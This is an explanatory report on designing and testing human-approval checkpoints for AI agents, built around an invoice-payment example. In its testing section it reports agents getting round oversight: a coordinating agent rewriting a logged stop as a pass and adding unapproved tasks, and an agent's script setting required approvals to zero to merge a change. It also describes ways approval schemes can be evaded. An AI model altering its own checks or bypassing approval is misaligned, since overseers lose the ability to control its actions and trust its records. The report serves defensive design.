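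*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels of autonomy, modelled on those for self-driving cars, as a starting point for discussion. Reavis is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. At Level 0, the AI only provides information. At Level 1, a person approves each action, and at Level 2, a person approves a whole plan or batch of actions. At Level 3, the agent acts alone within set boundaries and escalates anything outside them. At Level 4, people only monitor the agent and deal with exceptions. At Level 5, the agent can set its own goals, which Reavis considers inappropriate for companies today.

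The same number means different things in different schemes. A person still approves consequential actions at L4 in the Knight scheme, but nobody approves individual actions at Level 4 in Reavis's, and AIGA's T4 requires a human in the loop. A contract that specifies "level 4 oversight" without naming the scheme therefore leaves unclear which actions, if any, need human approval.

Under the rules in the action table, the invoice agent would be at L4 in the Knight scheme and Level 3 in Reavis's. Both labels would stay the same if the company raised its approval threshold from €5,000 to €500,000. A level describes the person's role but does not specify which actions should involve that person. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an L4 agent can reliably know when to seek approval.

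Reavis suggests that companies combine autonomy levels with types of action. For instance, a Level 3 agent that handles money would have limits on amounts and suppliers. Reavis also asks whether one system should have different levels for different actions. The invoice agent clearly should, because looking up an order needs less supervision than paying €48,000. An enforcement layer that checks each call can apply a different rule to each of these actions.

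Tiers and levels are more useful for deciding how carefully to examine an agent before launch. IMDA reports that the pharmaceutical company MSD uses five levels of agency for this purpose. Lower-level agents go through a light process, while higher-level agents need a review by the company's system architects and, where appropriate, testing. Companies can also combine tiers and levels. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the Knight levels within a system of risk tiers.

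Setting one level for the whole agent is also useful in an emergency. Reavis suggests an agent could drop from Level 3 to Level 1 when something unusual happens. If the invoice agent suddenly started paying dozens of unfamiliar suppliers, the company could require approval for all its actions until someone found out why.

### How much time each rule takes

Suppose that each review takes six minutes: enough to open the invoice, compare it with the order and check the account number. The company's 400 daily invoices then produce these workloads:

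| Payments that need approval | Reviews a day | Time a day | Payments that nobody reviews first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 40 hours | None |
| €5,000 or more | 20 | 2 hours | All 380 smaller payments, including ten to changed accounts |
| €5,000 or more, plus smaller ones with changed bank details | 30 | 3 hours | 370 smaller payments to accounts on file |

Forty hours is a full day's work for five people. If the company gave the job to one person for eight hours, each invoice would get 72 seconds, which might be enough to glance at the total but not to phone a supplier. Requiring human approval for every invoice could therefore mean that nobody examines any of them properly.

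A €5,000 threshold cuts the review work by 95% and still sends the €48,000 invoice to a reviewer. But if the ten small invoices with changed bank details were all fraudulent and each was for just under €5,000, the company would lose almost €50,000 in a day, slightly more than on the €48,000 invoice. Reviewing those ten takes one more hour, which seems well worth it.

The company could also drop the threshold and review only changed bank details. That would mean 11 reviews a day, taking 66 minutes in total. But both payments above €50,000 would go out without approval, and a genuine supplier with an unchanged account can still send an invoice for the wrong amount.

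Six minutes is probably too short to review a changed account, because the approver may have to call the supplier. If these 11 reviews took 20 minutes each, the three-hour workload would grow to about five and a half hours. The company should time some real reviews before deciding how many people it needs.

A dishonest supplier could get around even the three-hour rule by splitting one inflated €48,000 invoice into ten of €4,800. Each would be below the threshold and name the account on file, so the agent would pay all ten. Aylward lists a related threat to AIGA, "incremental compromise", in which small approved changes add up until they bypass the controls.

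To catch split payments, the company could hold any payment that brings a supplier's total for the past seven days to €5,000 or more. This would also hold up payments to honest suppliers who send many small invoices, so the company should first test the rule on a few months of old invoices and count the extra reviews. Someone who knows the rule could still spread the invoices over several weeks or several supplier names, so the company has to check for those patterns in later reviews.

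Software that checks only for a changed account number may also fail to flag a new supplier's first invoice, because there is no account on file to compare. The rule should treat a missing account as a mismatch.

### Many checkpoints or tight permissions

Those who favour many checkpoints point out that nobody can predict everything an agent might do. ASD (2026), commenting on an incident in August, warned that agents may find shortcuts that technically achieve a goal but conflict with the user's intention. It recommended having a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions. A company can't write a specific rule against a shortcut it hasn't thought of, but an approver may notice that a request looks odd.

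People get tired of approving requests, and some switch the checkpoints off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of individual requests from its coding agent. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. It is more worrying that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval.

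Anthropic replaced most of these approvals with an automated check, which caught 89% of dangerous commands in a test where people caught 13.6%. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. A check designed for code may also work less well on invoices. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

People might review an agent's actions more carefully if they had fewer, larger decisions to make. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of its agent's proposed plans and 3% of individual requests, although people may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it's unsafe. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes systems that ask for one decision on a whole plan or a group of related actions. Approving a whole plan would do little to catch changed bank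 details, since a plan to "pay today's invoices" doesn't include account numbers the agent hasn't read yet.

Tight permissions avoid the problem of fatigue because a fixed limit applies equally to every payment. IMDA advises companies to prefer limits of this kind. The payment system could refuse any account that is not on file, reject an invoice number it has already paid and cap the daily total. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands, which would make it more important that these limits need no approver.

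However, a limit does not stop harmful actions that fall within it, and it blocks some legitimate ones. If the supplier of the €48,000 invoice really has changed banks, the payment system will refuse a genuine payment, and a person will have to resolve the problem. Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

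For most companies, the best approach is to combine minimum permissions with human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, as ASD (2026) recommended in July. Restricting permissions blocks actions the agent should never take, and checkpoints let a person decide on actions that are sometimes right, depending on facts the agent can't verify.

In the invoice workflow, the payment system can refuse to pay any account that is not on file. Only a member of staff can add an account, after calling the supplier on a number the company already had. Payments of €5,000 or more still need approval, because a correct account number does not show that the supplier did the work. But staff now check bank details once for each new account instead of once for each payment.

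## Specifying what happens while a human decides

The invoice agent has requested the €48,000 payment, and the enforcement layer has held it because the account number doesn't match the one on file. The company has to specify what happens until someone decides, and what happens if nobody does. Otherwise, each developer has to guess. One might let the agent keep processing the same supplier's other invoices, and another might treat an hour without a response as approval.

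*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) gives unusual detail on what happens while a human decides. It is an individual Internet-Draft, and the current version is dated 5 September 2026. Sato wants to prevent agents from exceeding their authority, stalling without telling anyone, or continuing to work after their task has ended.

Three other designs make different choices:

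- **CHEQ.** Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025), in *CHEQ*, propose that an online service, such as a bank or an airline, should ask the user to confirm what an agent has requested. This Internet-Draft expired in April 2026 with its detailed protocol sections still blank.
- **Agent Governance Protocol (AGP).** This comes from BIAN, a banking industry network. BIAN's *AGP* describes version 0.9 as a stable draft. An action needs proof of the agent's authority, clearance under the company's policy and, where the policy asks for it, an approval.
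- **Agent Control Specification.** Microsoft defines the points at which software checks an agent's work against policies, and leaves most of the approval step to the company's own application.

### The five states of a request

In HEM, the agent's session is always in one of five states:

| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| Inactive | The agent works normally, within its policies |
| Pending | A person has to decide, and the agent can't change anything |
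| Resolved | A valid decision has arrived |
| Timeout | An approver has run out of time |
| Chain exhausted | No approver is left to ask |

Usually the session goes from inactive to pending to resolved, then back to inactive. If an approver doesn't answer, the session briefly enters timeout, then becomes pending again with the next approver.

If the company cancels the wider task while a request is pending, the session ends immediately and the enforcement layer notifies the approvers. Otherwise, someone could approve a payment from a run the company had already cancelled.

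### Who triggers the stop

The May 2026 version of Sato's draft had five triggers. For the invoice agent, they could work like this:

- **Policy:** a rule sends the action to a person, for example because the account number isn't on file.
- **Agent uncertainty:** the agent declares that it needs human judgement. The session stops even if the policy would allow the payment.
- **Threshold:** a value the company monitors reaches a limit, such as €200,000 in payments in one day. The company can choose to stop the agent or only notify someone.
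- **Ended task:** the company has suspended or abandoned the payment run, but the agent is still working. The approver can't approve more payments, only end the session, take more time or order a clean-up.
- **Conflicting laws:** no available action satisfies the law of every country involved.

The September version has ten triggers. The five new ones cover evidence of severe harm, evidence of illegal activity, and three stages of running out of a resource such as computing budget. For these, Sato forbids the enforcement layer from waiting for the agent to report uncertainty. The policy trigger doesn't depend on the agent's confidence either, so it is the one that reliably catches the €48,000 payment.

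An attacker can also exploit any trigger to keep the work halted, by making the agent ask for help repeatedly. Sato therefore requires a limit on how often an agent can ask.

Sato describes CHEQ as a protocol in which the agent chooses to ask for confirmation. That isn't how Rosenberg and colleagues describe it. In their design, the agent sends an ordinary request and the service applies its own policy, such as requiring confirmation for flights over $100. The process then runs as follows:

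1. The service replies that it has accepted the request but needs confirmation, and sends three web addresses.
2. The user opens one of them and logs in to a confirmation server, which retrieves the details of the request from the service.
3. The user accepts or rejects the request. If the user accepts, the confirmation server signs the details and returns them.
4. The agent collects the result from another of the addresses.

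The language model takes no part in the confirmation, so it can't misreport what the user decided. If a bank used CHEQ, the checkpoint could work even if the agent bypassed the company's own payment tool. But the bank would have to recognise that the request came from an agent, and an agent using an employee's logged-in browser might look just like the employee.

AGP relies more on what the agent declares. The agent's program registers each task with a risk level from low to critical, and a policy engine returns one of four verdicts: allow, require approval, deny, or quarantine, which holds the task for review. If the policy depends on the declared level, an agent that wrongly declares a task low-risk can avoid the checkpoint.

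A code sample in BIAN's *Open governance for autonomous AI agents* goes further and has the agent's program supply the verdict "allow" for a $4,200 invoice. This may only be a simplification for beginners, but a company that adopts AGP should still make sure the server reaches its own verdict from facts such as the amount and account number.

Microsoft's specification lets a policy intervene at eight points, from the agent's start-up to its shutdown. A payment rule belongs at the point just before a tool call, where the policy can examine the tool's inputs. The policy can allow the call, allow it with a warning, deny it or escalate it.

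Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which is adopting the specification, includes example approval rules for a financial company. The example requires approval for every transfer, which would mean 400 requests a day for the invoice agent, and allows any action that no rule covers. A company that copies the example should probably change both.

### What stops and what continues

While a HEM request is pending, the enforcement layer rejects every action that would change something, whatever permissions the agent holds. It does this before consulting any policy. The agent can still read data and plan its next steps.

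A broad freeze like this prevents workarounds. If only the €48,000 payment were paused, the agent might try to finish its task another way, for instance by splitting the invoice into smaller payments. The agent could also edit the order while the approver compared it with the invoice.

Sato is less clear about how far the freeze extends. One passage applies it to the whole session, but another gives each "governed object", such as a booking or an invoice, its own independent state. If the agent handles all 400 invoices in one session, a session-wide freeze would stop the other 399 while someone checks a single account number. The company can avoid this by giving each invoice its own session, or by writing the scope of the freeze into its specification.

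The other designs pause less of the agent's work while a human decides. In CHEQ, only the request waits, and nothing prevents the agent from sending a different one. In AGP, the task pauses, but other tasks can continue. Under Microsoft's specification, each policy check is independent of the others, so the company's application has to hold the payment, record that it is pending, and submit it for another check after the decision.

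For invoices, it is probably best to pause all payments to the affected supplier. If the new bank details are fraudulent, the company won't want to pay that supplier's other invoices until someone has looked into it, but it has no reason to keep other suppliers waiting.

### What the approver sees

A HEM request has to include:

- what triggered it and, for a policy trigger, a reference to the reason for the policy
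- the agent's goal, the action it requested and its stated confidence
- the current state of the invoice or other object
- the actions that the agent could take after an approval
- the agent's trust score, based on its past behaviour
- the list of approvers and the time limit

The enforcement layer signs the request, and nobody who passes it on can shorten or edit it.

This list doesn't explicitly include the two account numbers. A request that read "pay supplier invoice, confidence 0.97" could satisfy the format and give the approver no way to spot the fraud. The trust score could make things worse, because a long record of correct payments encourages automation bias even though it has no bearing on whether this invoice is genuine. The company should require the request to show the account on file next to the account on the invoice.

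AGP's main example has a similar gap. In BIAN's *How it works*, an agent proposes paying a vendor $125,000, and a human controller reviews the task, the vendor, the amount and the policy result. The example doesn't mention the destination account. A fraudster who posed as a genuine vendor and asked for the expected amount could pass that review.

CHEQ handles this better. The service sends the actual values it will use, along with descriptions a person can understand, and signs them so nobody can alter them on the way. In the example, the user sees the flight number, date and price. A bank could similarly show the account number.

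CHEQ can also keep sensitive information from the model. The agent asks only to "transfer funds", and the user enters the account numbers and amount on the bank's own page. That would suit a person moving money between two accounts better than it would suit the invoice agent, since someone would have to type in the details of 400 payments a day.

The wording of a request can also influence the decision. When a HEM request offers several options, Sato requires it to state the consequences of each one plainly, without urgent or emotional language. "This action will delete the booking record" is acceptable, but adding "unfortunately" is not. If the agent writes a loaded summary, the enforcement layer has to replace it with a neutral one. The agent also can't message the approver through another channel while the request is pending. These rules depend on software that recognises loaded language,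 and Sato gives no evidence of how well such software works.

### What the approver can decide

Sato's May version gives the approver five choices:

| Decision | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The action goes ahead if the policy permits it | Pay the €48,000 |
| Approve with constraints | The approver adds conditions to the policy check | Pay no more than €20,000 for now |
| Redirect | The agent takes a different action, if the policy permits it | Mark the invoice as disputed |
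| Terminate | The session ends and the agent loses its authorisation | Stop the agent because its requests look manipulated |
| Defer | The approver gets more time | Wait for the supplier to call back |

The September version adds a sixth, which lets the approver grant the agent more resources when it has run out.

None of the five options is a simple "no". To refuse the payment, an approver has to redirect the agent to something else or end the session. If the session covers the whole day's invoices, ending it over one suspicious account number stops all the work. Sato now accepts a plain refusal, but only in two special steps where the agent asks for clarification or confirmation before acting, and according to the draft, even this has yet to be confirmed. The company should add a refusal that cancels one payment and lets the rest of the work continue.

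CHEQ has the opposite limitation, since the user can only accept or reject. This choice is easy to understand, but an approver who would accept only part of a payment has to reject it and start again.

Conditional approval is useful only if the conditions last as long as the approval, and HEM is unclear about this. Suppose the approver limits the payment to €20,000, and this condition expires after an hour. Under Sato's rule, if the agent starts the payment after that hour, the enforcement layer checks it without the condition, so the full €48,000 could go out if the approval still counts. But Sato also defines an error message for attempts rejected because the condition has expired, which suggests that the approval should expire too. A company's specification should state that the two expire together.

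The approver's digital signature covers only the request's identifier, the approver, the type of decision and the time, not the conditions. If someone changed €20,000 to €40,000 in the conditions after the approver had signed, the signature would still be valid.

### Why approval does not override a policy

When an approver accepts a HEM request, the enforcement layer checks the action against the policy before it runs. If the policy forbids the action, it doesn't run. Sato reasons that the approver judges whether the action is appropriate in this case, but whether it is permitted at all depends on the policy, which rests on a different authority.

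In the invoice workflow, the €48,000 payment would still fail after approval because the new account isn't in the supplier file yet. A fraudster who deceived the approver or stole their password would also have to get the account into that file to receive the money.

Checking the policy after the decision also catches anything that changed during the wait. Other payments may have used up the daily limit, for example, or a colleague may have blocked the supplier.

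The best argument against this arrangement is that policies can be wrong, and the approver may be the first to notice. An approver who has just spoken to the supplier has newer information than whoever wrote the rule last year. For a payment, the delay while someone corrects the policy is usually tolerable. Where a delay could injure someone, the organisation may need an emergency override, but it should be a separate permission for named people, because letting ordinary approvals override policies would give every approver that power every day.

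The rule that sends an action to a person may itself be a prohibition, which developers can easily mishandle. An example in Sato's May version forbids the agent from finalising a booking unless a human approval is present. The approval satisfies only that condition, and every other prohibition stays in force. If the software doesn't pass the approval to the policy check, the payment will fail however often someone approves it.

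AGP follows the same principle. In BIAN's $125,000 example, the agent holds a capability token, which permits it to approve payments of up to $200,000, and the policy requires human approval above $100,000. All three checks have to clear. If someone revokes the token while the controller is still reading, the controller's approval has no effect. According to BIAN, the person who gave the agent its instructions can't override a policy violation either.

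Microsoft's specification leaves the matter to whoever writes the policy. The application supplies the policy with the action's approval status, along with other facts about the session. An "allow if approved" rule would therefore let an approval override everything else, even if the application reported that approval falsely.

### When nobody answers

Sato sets out the timeout rules in section 9 of the May version and leaves them almost unchanged in section 14 of the September version. Each approver gets a time limit of at least 60 seconds, which starts when the enforcement layer delivers the request or records an attempt to deliver it. If delivery fails, the request goes straight to the next approver.

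The company has to choose in advance what happens when the time runs out:

- **Escalate:** ask the next approver. This is the default while any are left.
- **Suspend:** keep the action blocked until someone sorts it out manually.
- **Terminate:** end the session and revoke the agent's authorisation.
- **Approve automatically:** go ahead, provided the policy permits it.

After the last approver, the only choices are to suspend or terminate, and the default is to suspend.

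Automatic approval after a timeout is the dangerous option. Sato prohibits it for actions the company has classed as high-value and for any request triggered by a policy, so the €48,000 could never be released just because nobody responded. But Sato doesn't clearly rule it out when the agent has asked for help. An agent could say it was unsure about a smaller payment, wait half an hour and receive permission because nobody had read the request. The company should prohibit automatic approval for all payments.

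Now suppose the company names two approvers for the €48,000 invoice and gives each of them 30 minutes. An approver can defer once per request, for no longer than the original time limit. With one deferral, the longest wait looks like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The first approver receives the request |
| 10:30:00 | At the last moment, the first approver defers for 30 minutes |
| 11:00:00 | The first approver's extended time runs out |
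| 11:00:30 | The second approver receives the request, at the latest time HEM allows |
| 11:30:30 | The second approver's time runs out, and the payment is suspended |

The total is 30 + 30 + 0.5 + 30 = 90.5 minutes. If the second approver also deferred, it would be 120.5 minutes.

Two other rules can change these figures. If a monitored threshold is crossed during the wait, the wait can be extended by an amount the company has set in advance. Sato's September version can also shorten the wait by introducing reminders, sent by default after five minutes without activity from the approver. After three unanswered reminders, the approver's time is up, whatever the original limit. With the default setting, a silent approver might lose the request after 15 to 20 minutes. A company that wants to give people the full 30 minutes would need an interval of at least ten minutes.

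The 90.5-minute maximum applies only to the wait for a decision. A suspended payment has no time limit. Sato leaves it to a "governance recovery process" without defining one, so the company has to set a deadline and name someone to clear suspended payments. Otherwise, a genuine supplier could wait weeks for payment because two people were in meetings on the same morning.

Thirty minutes is also too short if requests arrive together. The company's rules produce 30 reviews a day, which take six minutes each. If the agent processes all the invoices at 9:00, the first approver can finish five reviews before the other 25 requests time out. The second approver can finish another five, and by about 10:00 the remaining 20 are suspended, even though both approvers worked without a break. Deferring would help, but only if the approvers took the time to defer each request separately.

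A sensible time limit depends on how long the check takes and how much harm a delay would do. Cloudflare's developer guide includes an expense-approval workflow that waits for up to seven days. A supplier can usually wait a day or two for €48,000, and it may take a few hours to reach the right person by phone. Four working hours for each approver would be more realistic than 30 minutes.

CHEQ has no timeout, so an unanswered request could leave the agent checking for a result indefinitely. AGP's approval requests can have an expiry time, as BIAN's *Request approval* shows. AGP rejects any action with a missing or expired approval, so the payment doesn't go through if nobody responds. But the agent learns only that it can't proceed, and the company still has to decide whom to notify.

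### When the approver answers too quickly

An approver who accepts everything within seconds is a bigger danger than one who is slow. Sato tries to detect this with a "human readiness score" between 0 and 1. With the default weights, it is:

score = 0.25 × speed + 0.20 × variety + 0.20 × written reasons + 0.20 × session length + 0.15 × emotional signals

Each item runs from 0 (worrying) to 1 (fine). If the score falls below 0.40 and there is a second warning sign, such as three approvals in a row that each took under ten seconds, the approver can't approve anything for a set period (30 minutes by default).

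Suppose an approver starts the day by accepting ten almost identical requests in under three seconds each, without giving reasons. Speed and variety both score 0, while session length and emotional signals both score 1, which gives 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. The rest of the score depends on written reasons, but Sato recommends those only for approvals with constraints and doesn't define the value when none were due. If a product counts this as 0, the total stays at 0.35 and the approver is blocked. If it counts this as 1, the total is 0.55 and the approver doesn't even get a warning. Two products could therefore follow the draft and treat the same careless approver in opposite ways.

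An attacker could flood an approver with trivial requests to force a break at a convenient moment. To prevent this, Sato makes an exception to the rule, requiring an alert instead of a break if more than 40% of the recent requests behind the low score came from one agent session. If the invoice agent works in a single session, all its requests come from that session, so the break might never happen. Giving each invoice its own session doesn't solve this, because most of the score is calculated from the current session and would reset with every invoice.

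The idea is still worth keeping in a simpler form. The company could limit how many requests one person handles per hour and require the approver to enter the last four digits of the account number that the supplier confirmed by phone. Entering the digits takes a few seconds and is hard to do without making the call.

### How long an approval lasts

HEM accepts only one decision for each request and rejects any later one, which stops someone from resending an old approval. However, a plain approval has no expiry time. The draft also requires the enforcement layer to carry out the approved action if the policy permits it, but lets the agent repeat its original action after an approval. If a developer implemented both instructions literally, the supplier could receive €48,000 twice.

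An approval should therefore apply to one exact action. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes that approvers use their own digital keys to sign a description of the action, a one-time code and a validity period. If the agent then changes the account number or the amount, the approval no longer matches. Kumaresan (2026) points out in *counter-sign* that in many systems, the service that requests an approval can also fabricate it. Requiring the approver's own key addresses this weakness too.

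AGP rejects an approval that has expired by the time the agent submits the action. The payment service can also request a final check from AGP just before the money moves. BIAN's list of what that check covers includes the agent's identity, its permissions and the policy verdict, but not the approval. If there could be a long gap between submission and payment, the company should check the approval again before paying.

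BIAN also allows an approval to come from a person or a system, so a company that wants a person to decide has to specify that. AGP can require two or more approvers, which is worth considering for the two daily invoices above €50,000.

### A specification for the invoice agent

The company can now write its own requirements, whichever product it buys:

| Choice | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Who triggers the stop | The enforcement layer shall hold every payment of €5,000 or more and every payment to an account that is not on file, whatever the agent declares. |
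| What freezes | The enforcement layer shall block all payments to that supplier until an approver decides. Payments to other suppliers shall continue. |
| What the approver sees | The request shall show the amount, the matching order, the account on file and the account on the invoice. |
| What silence means | Each of two approvers shall have four working hours. If neither decides, the payment shall remain blocked, and the finance manager shall receive it for a decision by the end of the next working day. |
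| Which conditions are possible | An approver shall be able to refuse one payment without ending the session, and to limit its amount or date. Any condition shall last as long as the approval. |
| How long approval lasts | An approval shall permit one payment of the stated amount to the stated account, and shall expire at the end of the next working day. |

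## Testing whether a checkpoint works

Suppose a fraudster receives the €48,000 despite the checkpoint. Either the approver rejected the payment and the software sent it anyway, or the approver accepted it. These failures need different tests. Engineers can use dummy invoices and a test bank account to check whether the software acts on the approver's decision. The company has to show approvers bad requests to find out whether they notice them.

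### When the software does not follow the decision

In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether approval software both blocks rejected actions and completes approved ones. Both tests are necessary because a program that never does anything would pass the first. When the researchers ran such a program, it blocked all 100 rejected actions and completed none of the 100 approved ones.

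In the main experiment, agents handled customer orders in a simulated online shop. The researchers prepared 100 situations and ran each twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection. They judged the outcome by the changes in the shop's records, so an agent couldn't pass just by claiming to have finished.

| Model | Approved work completed | Rejected actions carried out |
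|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Seven of the 300 approvals stayed unfinished. In one, the customer had approved two changes, but the agent made only one and asked again about the other. In another, the agent confused the address on the customer's profile with the address on the order. At least one was arguably good behaviour, since the agent had found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm it.

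The researchers then ran another 3,300 approvals, of which 68 (about 2%) stayed unfinished. They had picked situations likely to cause trouble, so this is not an estimate of how often agents fail in everyday use. If a fault appears in 2% of runs, a company has only a one-in-three chance of finding it in 20 runs and needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance.

The software that pauses and resumes agents caused bigger losses than the models did. An agent built with Google's Agent Development Kit asked for two approvals at once. When both answers arrived in one reply, only one of the two approved cancellations went ahead. This happened with every model in all three tasks the researchers tried, but never when the answers arrived separately.

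CrewAI, another framework, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. It saved each approval, but after certain kinds of pause it never returned to the approved step. It blocked all 672 rejected actions, so testing only rejections would not have revealed the fault. After Deng and colleagues repaired the resume code, all 672 approved actions went through. The 50% failure rate comes from repeating 42 tasks under different conditions and doesn't mean that CrewAI loses half of all approvals.

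A lost approval can lead a company to pay a supplier twice. The approver believes the €48,000 has gone out, the supplier complains, and someone pays by hand. If an engineer later restarts the stuck workflow, the agent may pay again.

Users of n8n, a tool for building automated workflows, publish their designs for others to copy. The researchers could compare approval with rejection in 59 of these public workflows, and four (6.8%, 95% confidence interval 2.7% to 16.2%) carried out the action after a rejection. Three of the four sent a customer reply, queued a video or published a social media post without checking the person's decision. The fourth had a separate path for rejections, but that path wrote "Approved" in the status field.

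All four workflows contained an approval step, so an assessor who only looked for one would have passed them.

### When the request changes after approval

Approval can also fail when the situation changes before the agent acts. In a simulated bank, Deng and colleagues had a person approve a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up part of the reserve. The framework Agno made the transfer anyway in all four such runs with each model. In another test, the person withdrew one transfer and approved a different one, but Agno carried out the old transfer before it processed the new instruction.

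Software development has the same problem, because programmers often edit a change after a colleague has approved it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how the code platform GitHub handled this at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers. On protected parts of the code, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because someone had edited the change afterwards. On unprotected parts, an agent merged seven changes in 58 seconds, six of them on approvals for earlier versions.

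Conditions written in a comment also failed. One of Manji's engineers approved two changes "with one precondition". GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the precondition being met. If an approver accepts the €48,000 invoice and types "only after the supplier calls back", the payment could likewise go out before the call. The payment screen should therefore either enforce conditions or prevent approvers from entering them.

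### When the agent can operate the checkpoint

A checkpoint gives little protection if the agent can approve its own requests or decide whether the rules apply. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied nine pieces of work in seven of their own projects, including software, books and the paper itself. A person approved each stage. During the work, a coordinating agent regularly checked for changes to files that should have stayed the same, and it was supposed to stop if it found any.

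The agent reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped work in only four. Six of the 11 came from a program that synchronised files with the cloud, so this was less dangerous than it sounds. But the same agent ran the checks, recorded the results and decided whether to continue. Once, it logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change that entry to a pass, which failed only because the script edited the wrong row.

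The agent also overrode an approval step. It had asked whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, took an ambiguous reply as consent, and added four tasks to a plan that the authors had already approved. A reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks. The coordinating agent edited them and went ahead within two minutes, and the authors later had to order the changes reversed.

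Abdo and Brom also cite a startup where 71 of 263 merges "rested solely on an approval that an agent had submitted". The startup is Manji's Bashi AI, and the original paper confirms the figures. From 3 to 16 October 2026, GitHub let a change into the startup's main code only after an account other than the author's had approved it. All 263 merges met this rule, but for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent had submitted it.

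By Manji's account, some of the agent's approvals of those 71 changes passed on a decision Manji had made, and in others Manji had left the decision to the agent. Nobody recorded which approvals were which. The other 192 merges may not have been purely human decisions, because at least one engineer used agents to draft reviews.

The shared account also let agents change the approval rule. On 29 September, before the startup enforced the rule consistently, an agent's script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Manji now recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only people's approvals and letting only people change the settings. These remedies address the cause directly, but the startup had not yet tried them when the paper appeared.

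### Software tests for the invoice agent

These cases suggest the following tests, which the company can run with a test bank account:

| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| Approve a €48,000 payment | The supplier receives €48,000 exactly once, before the approval expires |
| Reject the payment and let the agent continue | No money reaches that account, in one payment or several |
| Approve two payments in one reply | Both go out |
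| Approve one payment and reject another at the same time | Only the approved payment goes out |
| Restart the software during the wait, then approve | The payment goes out once |
| Submit the same approval twice | The payment still goes out only once |
| Change the amount or account number after approval | Nothing goes out without a fresh approval |
| Withdraw the approval before payment | Nothing goes out |
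| Use up the daily limit after approval | Nothing goes out |
| Try to approve with the agent's own login | The system refuses |

The tester should check each result in the bank account, because an agent may report a payment that never happened. Faults in ordinary code often show up on the first run, and the lost cancellation in Google's framework occurred every time. Tests that require the model to remember and complete several approved actions need many more runs. The company should repeat all the tests whenever it changes the model, the framework or the approval rules.

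### How often people miss a bad request

A checkpoint's software can pass every test even if approvers accept whatever it shows them. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code is the largest controlled test so far of whether approvers do this. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

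The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Two other studies found that people missed far fewer:

| Source | Reviewers | How common bad requests were | Share of bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 86% |
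| Yan | 34 people without a software background | 7 of 18 | 40% |
| Wauters | Players of an online game | About 34% | About a third |

The row for Yan covers the people who had to decide on each action separately. In the game from *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), players made 409,000 decisions under time pressure.

People may have missed more bad requests in Anthropic's study because such requests were so rare. If so, companies could miss fraud for the same reason, since it is rare too. But the studies differ in other ways. Anthropic's testers weren't protecting their own work, and some of Yan's participants may have wanted the extra actions. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Finance staff guarding their employer's money might do better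 than the testers, but a company shouldn't assume so without a test.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with its automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

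*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a related argument about fatigue. In the paper, a reviewer who receives hundreds of routine requests approves a malicious one, while a reviewer who receives only five reads each with care. Asking more often can therefore be less safe. To illustrate the possible effect with Anthropic's figures, suppose all 11 of a day's invoices with changed bank details were fraudulent. A reviewer who caught 17% would stop about two of them, but one who caught 5% would stop about one every two days.

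### What a high approval rate does not show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and it later put the figure at 97%. The approval rate depends partly on how many requests deserved approval, so neither figure proves that people approve requests without reading them.

When bad requests are rare, a manager who sees only approval rates can hardly tell the best approver from the worst. If ten of 1,000 requests are bad, an approver who catches all ten and accepts the rest has an approval rate of 99%. One who accepts everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. One who accepts every good request but catches bad ones as rarely as Anthropic's testers did has a rate of about 99.9%.

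A high approval rate doesn't show that people trust the agent, either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure. Some approvals may not come from a person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent's actions go ahead automatically.

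Asking approvers how well they are doing won't help much in testing a checkpoint. Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control with all three designs, even though one design let through many more unrequested actions than the other two.

### Doctors have the same problem

Hospitals have relied on people to catch machines' mistakes for longer than most companies have used agents. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) argues that this arrangement shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and is not a reliable failsafe for patients.

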